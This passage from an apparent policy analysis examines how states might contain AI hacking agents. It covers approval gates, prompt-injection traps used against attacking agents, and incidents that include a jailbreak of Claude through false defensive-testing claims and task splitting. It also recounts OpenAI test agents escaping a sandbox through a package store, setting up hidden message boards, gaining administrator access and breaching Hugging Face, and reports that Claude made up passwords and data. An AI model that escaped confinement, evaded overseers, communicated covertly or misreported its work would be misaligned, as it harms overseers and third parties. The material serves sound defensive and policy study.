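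A broker that reads commands has a slightly better chance. It could stop a command that names the hospital. But computers inside an organisation usually have private addresses, and many organisations use the same ones. An address such as 10.0.0.12 could belong to a printer in the ministry or to a server full of patient records. To tell them apart, the broker would need a map of networks that the operator has never seen, and the agent is the one making that map. The command might also contain no address and just start a program that the agent had copied to machine 40 an hour earlier.

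The list of 256 addresses therefore limits only where the agent can connect first. From those machines, the agent can reach others through any number of further connections. When the operation starts, nobody knows how many machines the agent can reach, and the number grows each time it finds another password. The operator has the most control over scope before the first break-in, and that control weakens from then on. The log also becomes less useful, because it shows what the agent sent to machine 40 but not what machine 40 did next.

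The operator could limit the agent to a fixed set of actions on the first machine, such as listing and copying files. If the broker strictly enforced this limit, the hospital would be fairly safe. But then the agent could not move between machines, and on a large network the valuable information is rarely on the first machine an intruder enters. Alternatively, the agent could install a filter on machine 40 to block onward connections. The filter would run on the adversary's hardware, where the defenders might find it, and an agent with full control of the machine could remove it.

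A person could approve each move to a new machine, but that person would depend on the agent to report its moves and describe the machines honestly. Human hackers who work through a relay can also go beyond their scope, and a state deals with this by training them, giving them orders and punishing those who disobey. With an AI, the state has to rely on the model's own judgement about where to stop, at the point in the operation where the state is least able to check it.

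### Press reports about the NSA and Mythos

It is not publicly known whether the United States has connected an advanced commercial model to live targets. The first report came in April 2026, when two unnamed sources told Axios that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the NSA was using it. Anthropic had given about 40 organisations access to the model, and most of the other organisations were using it to search their own systems for weaknesses. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

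TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* summarises a June Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to the report, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to guide its use of the model and adapt it to particular applications. A person close to the arrangement told the newspaper that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

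TechSpot notes that, even if the report is correct, it is unclear whether the engineers were helping with live operations or whether Mythos was taking part in any. Some headlines were less cautious. The full headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* names China and Iran as the targets, but the article claims only that the model could be used there. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) and *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) followed within days, but they repeat the report and do not confirm it.

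There is somewhat firmer evidence that the government tested Mythos against its own systems. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, had told him the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. No agency had publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. Later that month, a US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems during a red-team test, an authorised exercise in which testers play the attackers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). This supports Warner's claim that there was a test, but finding vulnerabilities is a weaker result than breaking into almost all of the systems.

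The reports leave out nearly everything that matters for containment, including where the model runs, whether it has a connection to any target, and what checks its requests. "Offensive cyber operations" could mean that Mythos looks for flaws in a copy of a foreign router's software, which needs no relay, or that an agent moves through an Iranian network by itself. Engineers who adapt the model to particular applications might be working on either.

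Warner's account matters for an enclave whichever of these the NSA is doing. If the account is even roughly right, a classified network's ordinary defences would contain Mythos for less than a day once it got out of its enclave.

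## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude and the limits of human approval

Almost nothing is public about how the United States might connect an AI to live targets, but Anthropic has described in some detail how hackers did it. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking. The group used Anthropic's model, Claude, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and found that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

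### The model, the tools and the people

The hackers used Claude through Claude Code, a harness that Anthropic sells to programmers. They added their own framework, which broke each operation into small jobs, gave the jobs to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. One copy might look for weaknesses in a network while another tried out stolen passwords. The copies used ordinary open-source security tools on machines set up for the purpose. The model itself ran on Anthropic's servers and reached targets only through those machines, and Anthropic did not know what this relay was for.

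Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The hackers got round this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and telling the model it was helping with defensive tests. They also split the operation into small jobs that each looked harmless on their own.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, far too many for a person to read. People chose the targets and decided when Claude could go from scouting a network to breaking in, whether it could use stolen passwords to reach more machines, and which data the group would take and keep.

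In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours to scout a target, find a weakness, build an attack and break in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a victim's database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes on the results.

These approvals came rather late. Claude had already tested the attack on the target before anyone approved the break-in. In the database example, it logged in, created an account through which the hackers could return, and downloaded the results before a person reviewed them. By then, it had done most of what the database's owner would object to.

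Claude also made mistakes. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, presented public information as important discoveries and occasionally made up data. The hackers had to check all its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The mistakes are also a problem for human approval, because the people approving each stage were reading reports that Claude had written.

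### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, who complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that the report included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations check whether the same hackers had attacked them. A consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Another critic called it "marketing guff" in a BleepingComputer story reproduced by the AI Incident Database. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information but got no answer. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which tasks the AI had sped up or how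 often people had to intervene.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered some of this in CyberScoop. He said the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs but did not want to publish them. He also described the AI as less independent than the report's summary does. He said that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part of the system, and that Claude did not start testing a target's defences until a person had reviewed its list of what it had found there. Klein thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without the AI.

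The figure of 80 to 90 percent for Claude's share of the tactical work is a rough estimate. Anthropic inferred it from the volume and timing of requests, did not define a unit of tactical work, and presumably left out the labour of building the framework. The company also sells Claude to defenders, so it had some reason to make the attack sound formidable. But these critics mostly disputed how new the campaign was and how useful the report was to defenders, and none denied that the campaign happened. The problems with the approvals would be much the same if Claude had done 60 percent of the work.

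### The vendor's off switch

Anthropic could cut the hackers off from Claude by closing their accounts. In one respect, this is better containment than any relay offers. A relay can't monitor an agent that moves beyond the first machine it enters, but the agent still needs the model for each new decision, so whoever runs the model can stop all the agents that depend on it at once.

The vendor can also watch the operation. Klein told CyberScoop that the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Claude had sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, so that data presumably passed through Anthropic's servers too. Few states would want a company in a rival country to know this much about their spying. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said she would have expected Chinese state hackers to build something in-house and suspected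 that they wanted to be seen, though they may just have wanted a better model.

Cutting off the group's access to Claude took time, however. Some intrusions had succeeded before Anthropic intervened, and it then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them. Banning an account does not remove a back door or recover a stolen document. The group also seems to have passed some of its access to victims' systems to other teams, who could continue without Claude, and it could presumably connect its framework to another model.

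A vendor sees less of how its model is used when customers build their own agents on it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot reliably link separate requests from such customers into one session of work, and that it cannot always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

A state can escape the vendor's control by running the model itself from its own copy of the weights. This gives it the privacy that GTG-1002 lacked, and no outsider can shut its operation down. It can also retrain the model to stop refusing. A vendor's refusals hindered Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after OpenAI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models.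 These refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, whose weights anyone can download. A state whose model refused in the middle of an operation would have the same reason to switch.

A state that holds the weights can stop the model by shutting down its own servers, but it also wants the operation to succeed. Anthropic had no stake in GTG-1002's success and could act on behalf of the people whose networks the group had entered. Third parties lose that outside check when a state runs the model alone. If the state puts copies of the model on compromised machines abroad, shutting down its own servers will not stop those copies.

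When a vendor's model runs on a classified government network, the vendor may have a contract that limits how the government can use it, and even engineers on site, but it is unlikely to see every request. The operator would have to rely mainly on its own staff to notice a problem and stop the AI, and an approval gate is meant to let them do that.

### Approving every action, each stage or only the mission

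The operator can require a person's permission for every action the agent takes, for each stage of the operation, or only for the mission as a whole. The phrase "human in the loop", which the US Army uses in its policy, could describe any of these, but they take vastly different amounts of human time.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how many actions a person might realistically have to approve. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which reports about 17,600 recovered actions. At one minute each, approving them would take about 293 hours. The actions took place over about 108 hours, so three people would have had to be on duty at all times to keep up with the agents. The true number of actions was probably higher, since Hugging Face counted only those it could recover.

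Even after the intrusion, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log, as its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains. It sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters. Approving one cluster a minute would take 105 hours, so one person would still have had to work almost without a break for the whole intrusion. But Hugging Face made the clusters afterwards, and an agent that decides each step from the result of the last one cannot submit a whole cluster for approval in advance.

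Most of the 17,600 actions failed, as Forlini notes, so the reviewers would have spent most of their time on actions that achieved nothing, and they could not have known beforehand which ones would matter. GTG-1002 would have been even harder to supervise this way, because at two requests a second, one hour of its work would need 120 hours of review at one minute per request.

Approving each stage takes far less time. CyberScoop counted at least four points in GTG-1002's process where a person checked Claude's work. If all 30 targets had needed four approvals of ten minutes each, the total would have been 20 hours, or half a work week for one person. The actual total was probably lower because most of the intrusions did not get far enough to need all four.

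The weakness of this method is that no human reviews what the agent does between approvals. Someone who lets the agent use stolen passwords to reach more machines has approved an unknown number of logins on computers that nobody on the operator's side has seen. If one of those computers belongs to a third party, the agent may copy its files before the next approval. The operator can require approval for each new network, but has to trust the agent to recognise when it has reached one.

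A commander who approves only the mission makes one decision, setting the target, the purpose and the limits, and the agent does the rest at full speed. This is the only arrangement of the three that would let a state break into hundreds of networks in a few hours. But the commander has to decide before the agent has learned anything. In Dubber and Lazar's imagined attack on an election, the agent decided to wipe the voter registrations only after breaking in. A commander who had approved "disrupt the election" would have unknowingly approved wiping the registrations too.

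### How well people judge the requests

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed 80 volunteers as they approved or denied requests from an agent doing office work, which gives a comparison for the figure of one minute per action. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied the raw invoices into a file and then asked permission to send it to the auditor. The agent was allowed to send files and the auditor was an approved recipient, so the request looked fine to anyone who did not know where the file had come from.

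Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The last column below applies their median times to the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Time for 17,600 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds | 80 hours |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds | 114 hours |
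| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds | 189 hours |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds | 162 hours |

The volunteers decided more than one request a minute, but those who decided fastest also approved the most forbidden requests. Giving them more information reduced these approvals considerably. Stating the consequence seemed to reduce them further, though the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the requests they should have refused. The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media, with only 20 in each group, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. GTG-1002 had exploited the same weakness in Claude, which also judged tasks one at a time without seeing their combined purpose.

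Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Hossain and colleagues cite research that found people get used to consent dialogs and accept them almost automatically. They also cite evidence that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI unless the explanations make its answers easier to check. An interface that helped people find errors in agents' records faster also gave them false confidence.

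Coding agents ask for permission often, and their users nearly always grant it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands that users were right to accept, so these figures are weak evidence that users approve requests carelessly.

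Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, in which another AI model reviews each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify making that check the default, and the testers may have cared less than real users because they were not working on their own projects. But the drop during a session is consistent with fatigue, and a person approving actions in a hacking operation would reach 50 requests within the first hour.

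A reviewer in an offensive operation would also have a harder task than the testers, who had to spot one dangerous command among ordinary ones. A hacking agent routinely requests approval for alarming commands. The command to log in with a stolen password can look the same whether the machine is one the operator wants to attack or one that belongs to a bystander. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most products ask for approval by showing a raw command on a single line. A trained operator could at least read the command, but even a short one can start a long program that the prompt does not show.

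Many users let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents' handling of files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

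The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of its turns versus 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had switched from approving actions to watching and intervening when something went wrong. This may be sensible for programmers, who can usually test the result and undo a mistake. It works less well when the agent makes several requests a second and the mistake is on someone else's computer.

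Another idea is to have people write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who approved each action separately. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules. A commander who writes "ask first" into an agent's orders would likewise leave the decision to someone with less time to think about it.

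People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach, not because they see a danger, but they are reading them. This is some evidence for having people approve stages instead of single actions.

### Gates that inform a decision

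Human approval gates are most useful before steps that nobody can undo, such as wiping a server or releasing a program that spreads by itself. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to save people's attention for such steps. Fixed rules sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could reverse them. The rules block the most dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and send only the rest to a person.

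Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions could greatly reduce the number to review. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions taken by agents on its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, a person would have had to review about 140 of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face, and could have spent ten minutes on each within three eight-hour shifts. The rate would probably be higher in a hacking operation, because software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, but a small team could handle the reviews even if it were five times as high.

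An automatic sorter makes mistakes too, though. Anthropic's automatic check missed 17 percent of a small set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. When it missed one, it had usually detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic cautions that the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. An operator would probably do best to use both, running the automatic check on every action and having people review the few that matter most.

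Approval gates can also establish who is responsible. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* cites concerns that accountability becomes harder to trace when an AI acts on its own. With a gate, a named officer decides before the act, which gives the officer a reason to ask questions and investigators a place to start. An officer who took ten minutes to approve wiping a server can fairly be held responsible for it, but it would be much less fair to blame one who approved request number 9,000 in 16 seconds near the end of a shift. With rushed approvals like that, the gate only records a decision, and it may mainly protect the commander who set it up, because a junior officer's name is on the approval.

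To make a real decision, the reviewer needs to see the exact action, the mission's limits and what the action would do in combination with earlier ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action. This information should not come from the agent, since an agent that invents passwords can also invent reasons for approval. Anthropic's automatic check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get a bad action approved. Hossain and colleagues' interface relies on a separate recorder for the same reason. For a hacking agent, a relay's log could provide this separate record, but only as far as the first machine the agent enters.

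The reviewer also needs enough time, and the authority to say no even when an operation is going well. A refusal must also keep the agent from reaching the same goal another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way forward when someone denies them permission. Claude Code's automatic check allows for this by handing control back to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. A hacking operation would need a similar limit, because an agent that cannot enter a network one way may try five others, and a tired reviewer could let one through.

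An operator can test its approval gates by copying Anthropic's experiment. It could occasionally slip in requests that its reviewing officers ought to refuse, such as a login to a machine outside the operation's scope, and count how many they catch. This would take almost no effort and would show when the officers had stopped reading the requests.

Such a test cannot cover every kind of mistake, because some of the evidence comes from the target. If the adversary has labelled a hospital's server as a ministry archive, the label may mislead both the agent and a careful officer who reads the unedited reply.

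## Experiments in which the target takes over the attacking AI

An adversary can mislabel a server or, worse, write text that the agent mistakes for an order. The operator's orders, the agent's earlier notes and the target's replies all reach the model as text. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), a study of coding agents, describes a tendency to confuse the user's data with the system's instructions. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this weakness prompt injection.

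*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) traces the weakness to how these models choose each word. A model weighs all the text it is given, and nothing in that process separates trusted text from untrusted text. Developers can label a reply from the target as data and train the model to respect the label, but the label is itself only text. In one of the paper's demonstrations, the model seemed to treat such a label as a sign that it could trust the reply.

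An attacking agent has to read the target's replies, so the defender can plant text in them to stop the agent, send it after something worthless, or gain access to its operator's machine.

### The first experiments, in 2024

In *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, a Cambridge master's thesis, Heckel (2024) gave an agent ordinary hacking tools and ran it on an isolated network. The agent used Llama 405B or Mistral Large 2, which anyone can download, or OpenAI's GPT-4o. The network contained a vulnerable machine and a decoy, or honeypot, that carried one of three kinds of planted text. Heckel ran each combination three times, then repeated the runs after warning the agent that it might meet a prompt injection.

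| Purpose of the planted text | Worked on unwarned agents | Worked on warned agents |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade the agent to stop | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Make it run a command | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Make it fetch and run a fake attack tool | 6.5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The half in the last row is a partial success. The agents mostly noticed the appeals to stop but carried on with the attack. Once warned, GPT-4o rejected the planted command every time, but it still ran the fake tool every time. Llama fell for the fake tool less often, partly because it often inspected the tool first and then ran out of permitted steps. Nine runs are too few for a reliable percentage, but they show that a warning alone was not enough to protect the agents.

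In a larger experiment that autumn, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built Mantis, a system that runs decoy services beside a machine's real ones (*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, 2024). When an agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis adds planted text to the decoy's reply. In one version, the text is meant to make the agent give the defender control of the machine it is working from. In another, the text lures the agent into an endless tree of fake folders, where it wastes time and its operator's money.

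The researchers tested Mantis against three hacking agents, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the main models, and ran each combination ten times. Without Mantis, the agents broke into the practice machines in at least six of ten runs, and usually in nine or ten. With Mantis, the defender achieved its aim in about 95 percent of runs, and the agents succeeded in less than 3 percent. The researchers never saw an agent turn back once it entered the fake folders.

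Mantis also hides its text from people who view the reply in an ordinary terminal or browser. An officer at an approval gate could therefore read the reply on screen, see nothing odd, and approve the command that the hidden text had prompted. The officer would need to read the raw data that the model received, which takes longer.

All three practice machines in the main experiment were rated "very easy". This was a sensible choice because an agent is least likely to pursue a decoy when the real weakness is easy to find. The researchers also had little alternative, because their best agent failed every time on two harder machines, even without Mantis. The result therefore provides little evidence about agents that can finish a 32-step intrusion.

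### Newer models and hardened agents

By 2025, developers were trying to protect hacking agents from being taken over by their targets. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested CAI, an open-source hacking agent from Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, by attacking it with 14 kinds of planted text, ten times each. Without protection, 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average. After the developers added several layers of protection, including filters on the target's replies, none of the 140 attempts succeeded.

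The developers knew these attacks when they built the filters, so the zero result is weak evidence of how the filters would handle attacks the developers had not seen. They call their protection fragile and expect new model capabilities to create ways around it.

A different trick did work on CAI a year later. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested eight hacking agents, each with two current models and three runs per model. The decoy was designed to make the agent reveal its API key, the secret code that gives its operator access to the model. Agents revealed the key in 9 of 48 runs, which were five of CAI's six runs and four of PentestAgent's six. CAI's instructions tell the model to check replies for malicious content, but it is unclear whether the filters from 2025 were running.

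The other agents kept their keys, for at least two reasons. Three agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in all 18 of their runs the model recognised the attempt to steal a credential and refused. An agent called Strix ran its tools in a sandbox that could not reach the key, so it could not have revealed the key even if the attack had fooled the model. The choice of model also mattered for the two agents that failed, which gave up the key in all six runs with the smaller DeepSeek model and in three of six with the larger one.

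The trap also did little to protect the real target. The agents broke into it in 38 of the 48 runs, compared with 46 when there was no defence. Mantis had held its attackers' success rate below 3 percent, but the two experiments used different traps and targets, so better models may explain only part of the gap. Pasquini himself now looks for other methods. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues note in *Say Shibboleth* (2026) that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist injection.

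An operator can also teach its agent to recognise decoys. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) compared two versions of an agent that differed only in their instructions. One version received a list of known signs of common decoys and how to interpret them. It identified 97 percent of the decoys, while the other identified 19 percent, although both had seen nearly the same evidence. False alarms about the real service stayed at 0.7 percent.

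An intelligence service could easily write such instructions. But Cordeiro and colleagues used popular open-source decoys whose telltale signs other researchers had already published, so the instructions would help less against a decoy that another intelligence service had built for the purpose.

A trap also has to be somewhere the agent will look. In a small experiment in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), an agent ignored every decoy because it had already found a real leaked key. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one in the same place, and another small model took the bait in 19 of 20 runs. Both models were far less capable than the best available. Still, an adversary that has noticed an intruder in its network is well placed to put bait where the intruder will look next.

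### Traps that need no injection

The return channel would still be dangerous even if developers solved prompt injection, because the agent also takes files from the target and treats what it finds there as true. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a 2025 study by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, tested defences that relied mostly on deception without injection. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, these defences protected all eleven practice machines in the study's tests, though the attacking agents had no special instructions for recognising deception.

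In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), the decoy offers the agent a program that it seems to need for its attack. The agent downloads the program and runs it on its own machine, which gives the defender control. The attack works because the model makes a bad decision about a file, as a careless human hacker might, not because it mistakes data for an instruction.

An adversary may prefer to feed the agent false information rather than take it over. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that quietly moves a suspected attacker to an isolated copy of the service. In the experiments, every real target stayed safe, and every confirmed break-in happened on the copy. For a spy agency, this could be worse than a failed operation, because the agent would report success and analysts might spend months studying documents the adversary had chosen.

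The agent can also give its operator away. A relay hides the operator's address, but the target still sees how the agent writes and behaves. The traps in *Say Shibboleth* require the agent to do something revealing, such as write a short record, before it can reach its goal. From these interactions, the researchers identified the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time. In a separate test, they identified the right harness out of four 92 percent of the time. Agents told to give a false name still left useful clues in their writing.

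An adversary could use such habits to link a state's operations, even if the state runs them through separate relays. Knowing which model the state uses also helps the adversary prepare. If anyone can download or rent that model, the adversary can test traps on a copy until one works.

### What a hijacked agent can reach

None of these experiments set an intelligence service's agent against another intelligence service. Most of the agents were tools that anyone can download, and the targets were practice systems. A state would probably choose a model that resists injection, warn it about decoys and filter what it reads. Its adversary would also have time and money, and could keep trying. If an agent rejects 99 percent of planted texts and the adversary plants 100 of them, the chance that at least one works is about 63 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. They wouldn't be fully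 independent, since an agent that rejects one text will probably reject a similar one, but an operator should still assume that its agent will be fooled at some point.

A relay gives little protection against this kind of hijacking, because it has to bring the target's content back to the agent. The damage depends mostly on what the agent can reach on the operator's side. If the agent's machine holds passwords for the rest of the operator's network, whoever hijacks the agent has a way into an intelligence service. Running the agent in a nearly empty sandbox limits the hijacker to that sandbox. This separation also helps if an agent turns on its operator without outside prompting.

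The most valuable measure is therefore to give the agent no credentials for the operator's systems, as with Strix. This works even when the model has been completely fooled. The key for accessing the model can stay in a separate program that passes text back and forth. Heckel's design similarly put the agent's control software and the hacking tools on separate machines, so that an adversary who took over the machine with the tools would not automatically get the control software.

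This measure makes the agent less useful because it cannot look up a secret report or fetch a new tool by itself. A person or a very limited service has to supply each item, and the adversary might steal any item supplied. Some secrets have to stay within the agent's reach anyway, including the passwords it has stolen and the tools for the current job.

Separating the agent from its operator's home networks also does not protect third parties. A hijacked agent still has its hacking skills and a working connection through the relay. The adversary could use it to attack a hospital in another country through the target's own network, and investigators there would find a trail leading to the state that sent the agent.

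Discarding the agent's environment after each operation removes any back door the adversary has left there. CAI can run its tools in a container, a kind of sandbox that resets after each session. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning caution that a flaw in the container software could still let an intruder escape. A larger problem is that a reset at the end of an operation could come far too late, since their hijackings took about 20 seconds and an espionage operation may last for months.

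The operator could instead reset the environment every day. But the agent would lose its map of the target's network and the passwords it had found unless someone carried them over. The notes used to carry them over can also contain planted text. Heckel suggests that storage and tools shared between agents could let a defender undermine an entire operation. Each operation therefore needs its own storage, and whatever passes from one day to the next should be short and in a fixed format. These precautions take time and mean repeating work.

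Filtering the target's replies takes the least computing time of any measure, since CAI's protections added only about 12 milliseconds. The main drawback is that a filter strict enough to catch every planted instruction would probably also remove many of the scripts, commands and passwords a hacking agent looks for. Some harnesses mask passwords from the model as a precaution. Pasquini and Reworr's team found that if the agent then tries to log in with the masked version, it reveals which harness it uses.

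Filters work best early in an operation. Heckel notes that planted text may never influence the agent if ordinary scripts do the first scouting. A script could pass the model only a list of open connections on each machine and drop everything else. Once inside, the agent has to read mail and documents to find what its operator wants, and a filter this strict would stop it from doing so. A looser filter would still let through a false document that contains no instructions.

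## The OpenAI agents that broke into their own company's systems and Hugging Face

An agent can also attack its operator's systems when no adversary has planted anything for it to read. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a sandbox intended to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, broke into Hugging Face, and took administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network. A state that wants to run such agents would be in OpenAI's position, so the breach at OpenAI matters to it at least as much as the one at Hugging Face.

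The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to use a known weakness to break into a piece of software and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test without the filters that block hacking in its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at their best. Two models took part in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of it. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with hard tasks and to work with other agents.

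### A sandbox with a package store

Each agent worked in its own container, with a command line and other programming tools. The containers had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents needed software packages, the ready-made components that programmers build on. OpenAI ran an internal package store, using the commercial product Artifactory, that fetched packages from the public internet and passed them to the containers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the store had internet access only for this purpose.

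This compromise meant that no agent had to contact an outside server, and it let OpenAI control the traffic in one place. But its security depended on the store, a large program that took requests from the agents and could itself reach the internet. Giving the agents access to such a program breaks Lampson's rule for confined programs.

The store also connected the agents to each other. They were meant to work alone, but many of their containers used the same login for the store, and the agents in them could leave files there for each other. In Lampson's terms, OpenAI had given the agents a storage channel. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of the incident, notes that the store product does not seem designed to keep its users' activity apart.

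### The warnings from May to July

The first serious sign came on 8 May, during a training run in which OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break into the store to use its internet connection. It failed, but it left a file behind. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. A day later, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. Their shared login allowed this, so they did not have to break anything.

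By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store, partly by using the notes. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store and created accounts for themselves. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were exchanging messages through the store and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call responders nevertheless advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among several warnings that OpenAI failed to act on.

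The run continued for another week, until the agents overloaded the store and crashed it late on 4 July. While investigating the outage, staff found the unauthorised account and took the store offline on 5 July. By then the agents had been its administrators for nine days. An agent that cared more about staying hidden, as a human spy would, might have avoided crashing the server and kept its access for longer.

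OpenAI removed the shared login, blocked the routes the agents had used and brought a rebuilt store online. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had found another way to reach the internet through the store, and by that evening they had a new message board.

The rebuild had erased the old notes, but OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the store this way. Its investigators later found that training had rewarded some improvised collaboration between agents. Resetting a sandbox does not remove behavior that a model learned in training.

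### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 9 July, two agents independently gained control of the virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) around their containers, which was supposed to hold them. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It got around the controls by sending its traffic through the store, which they allowed to connect.

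Several agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from having access to a single server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

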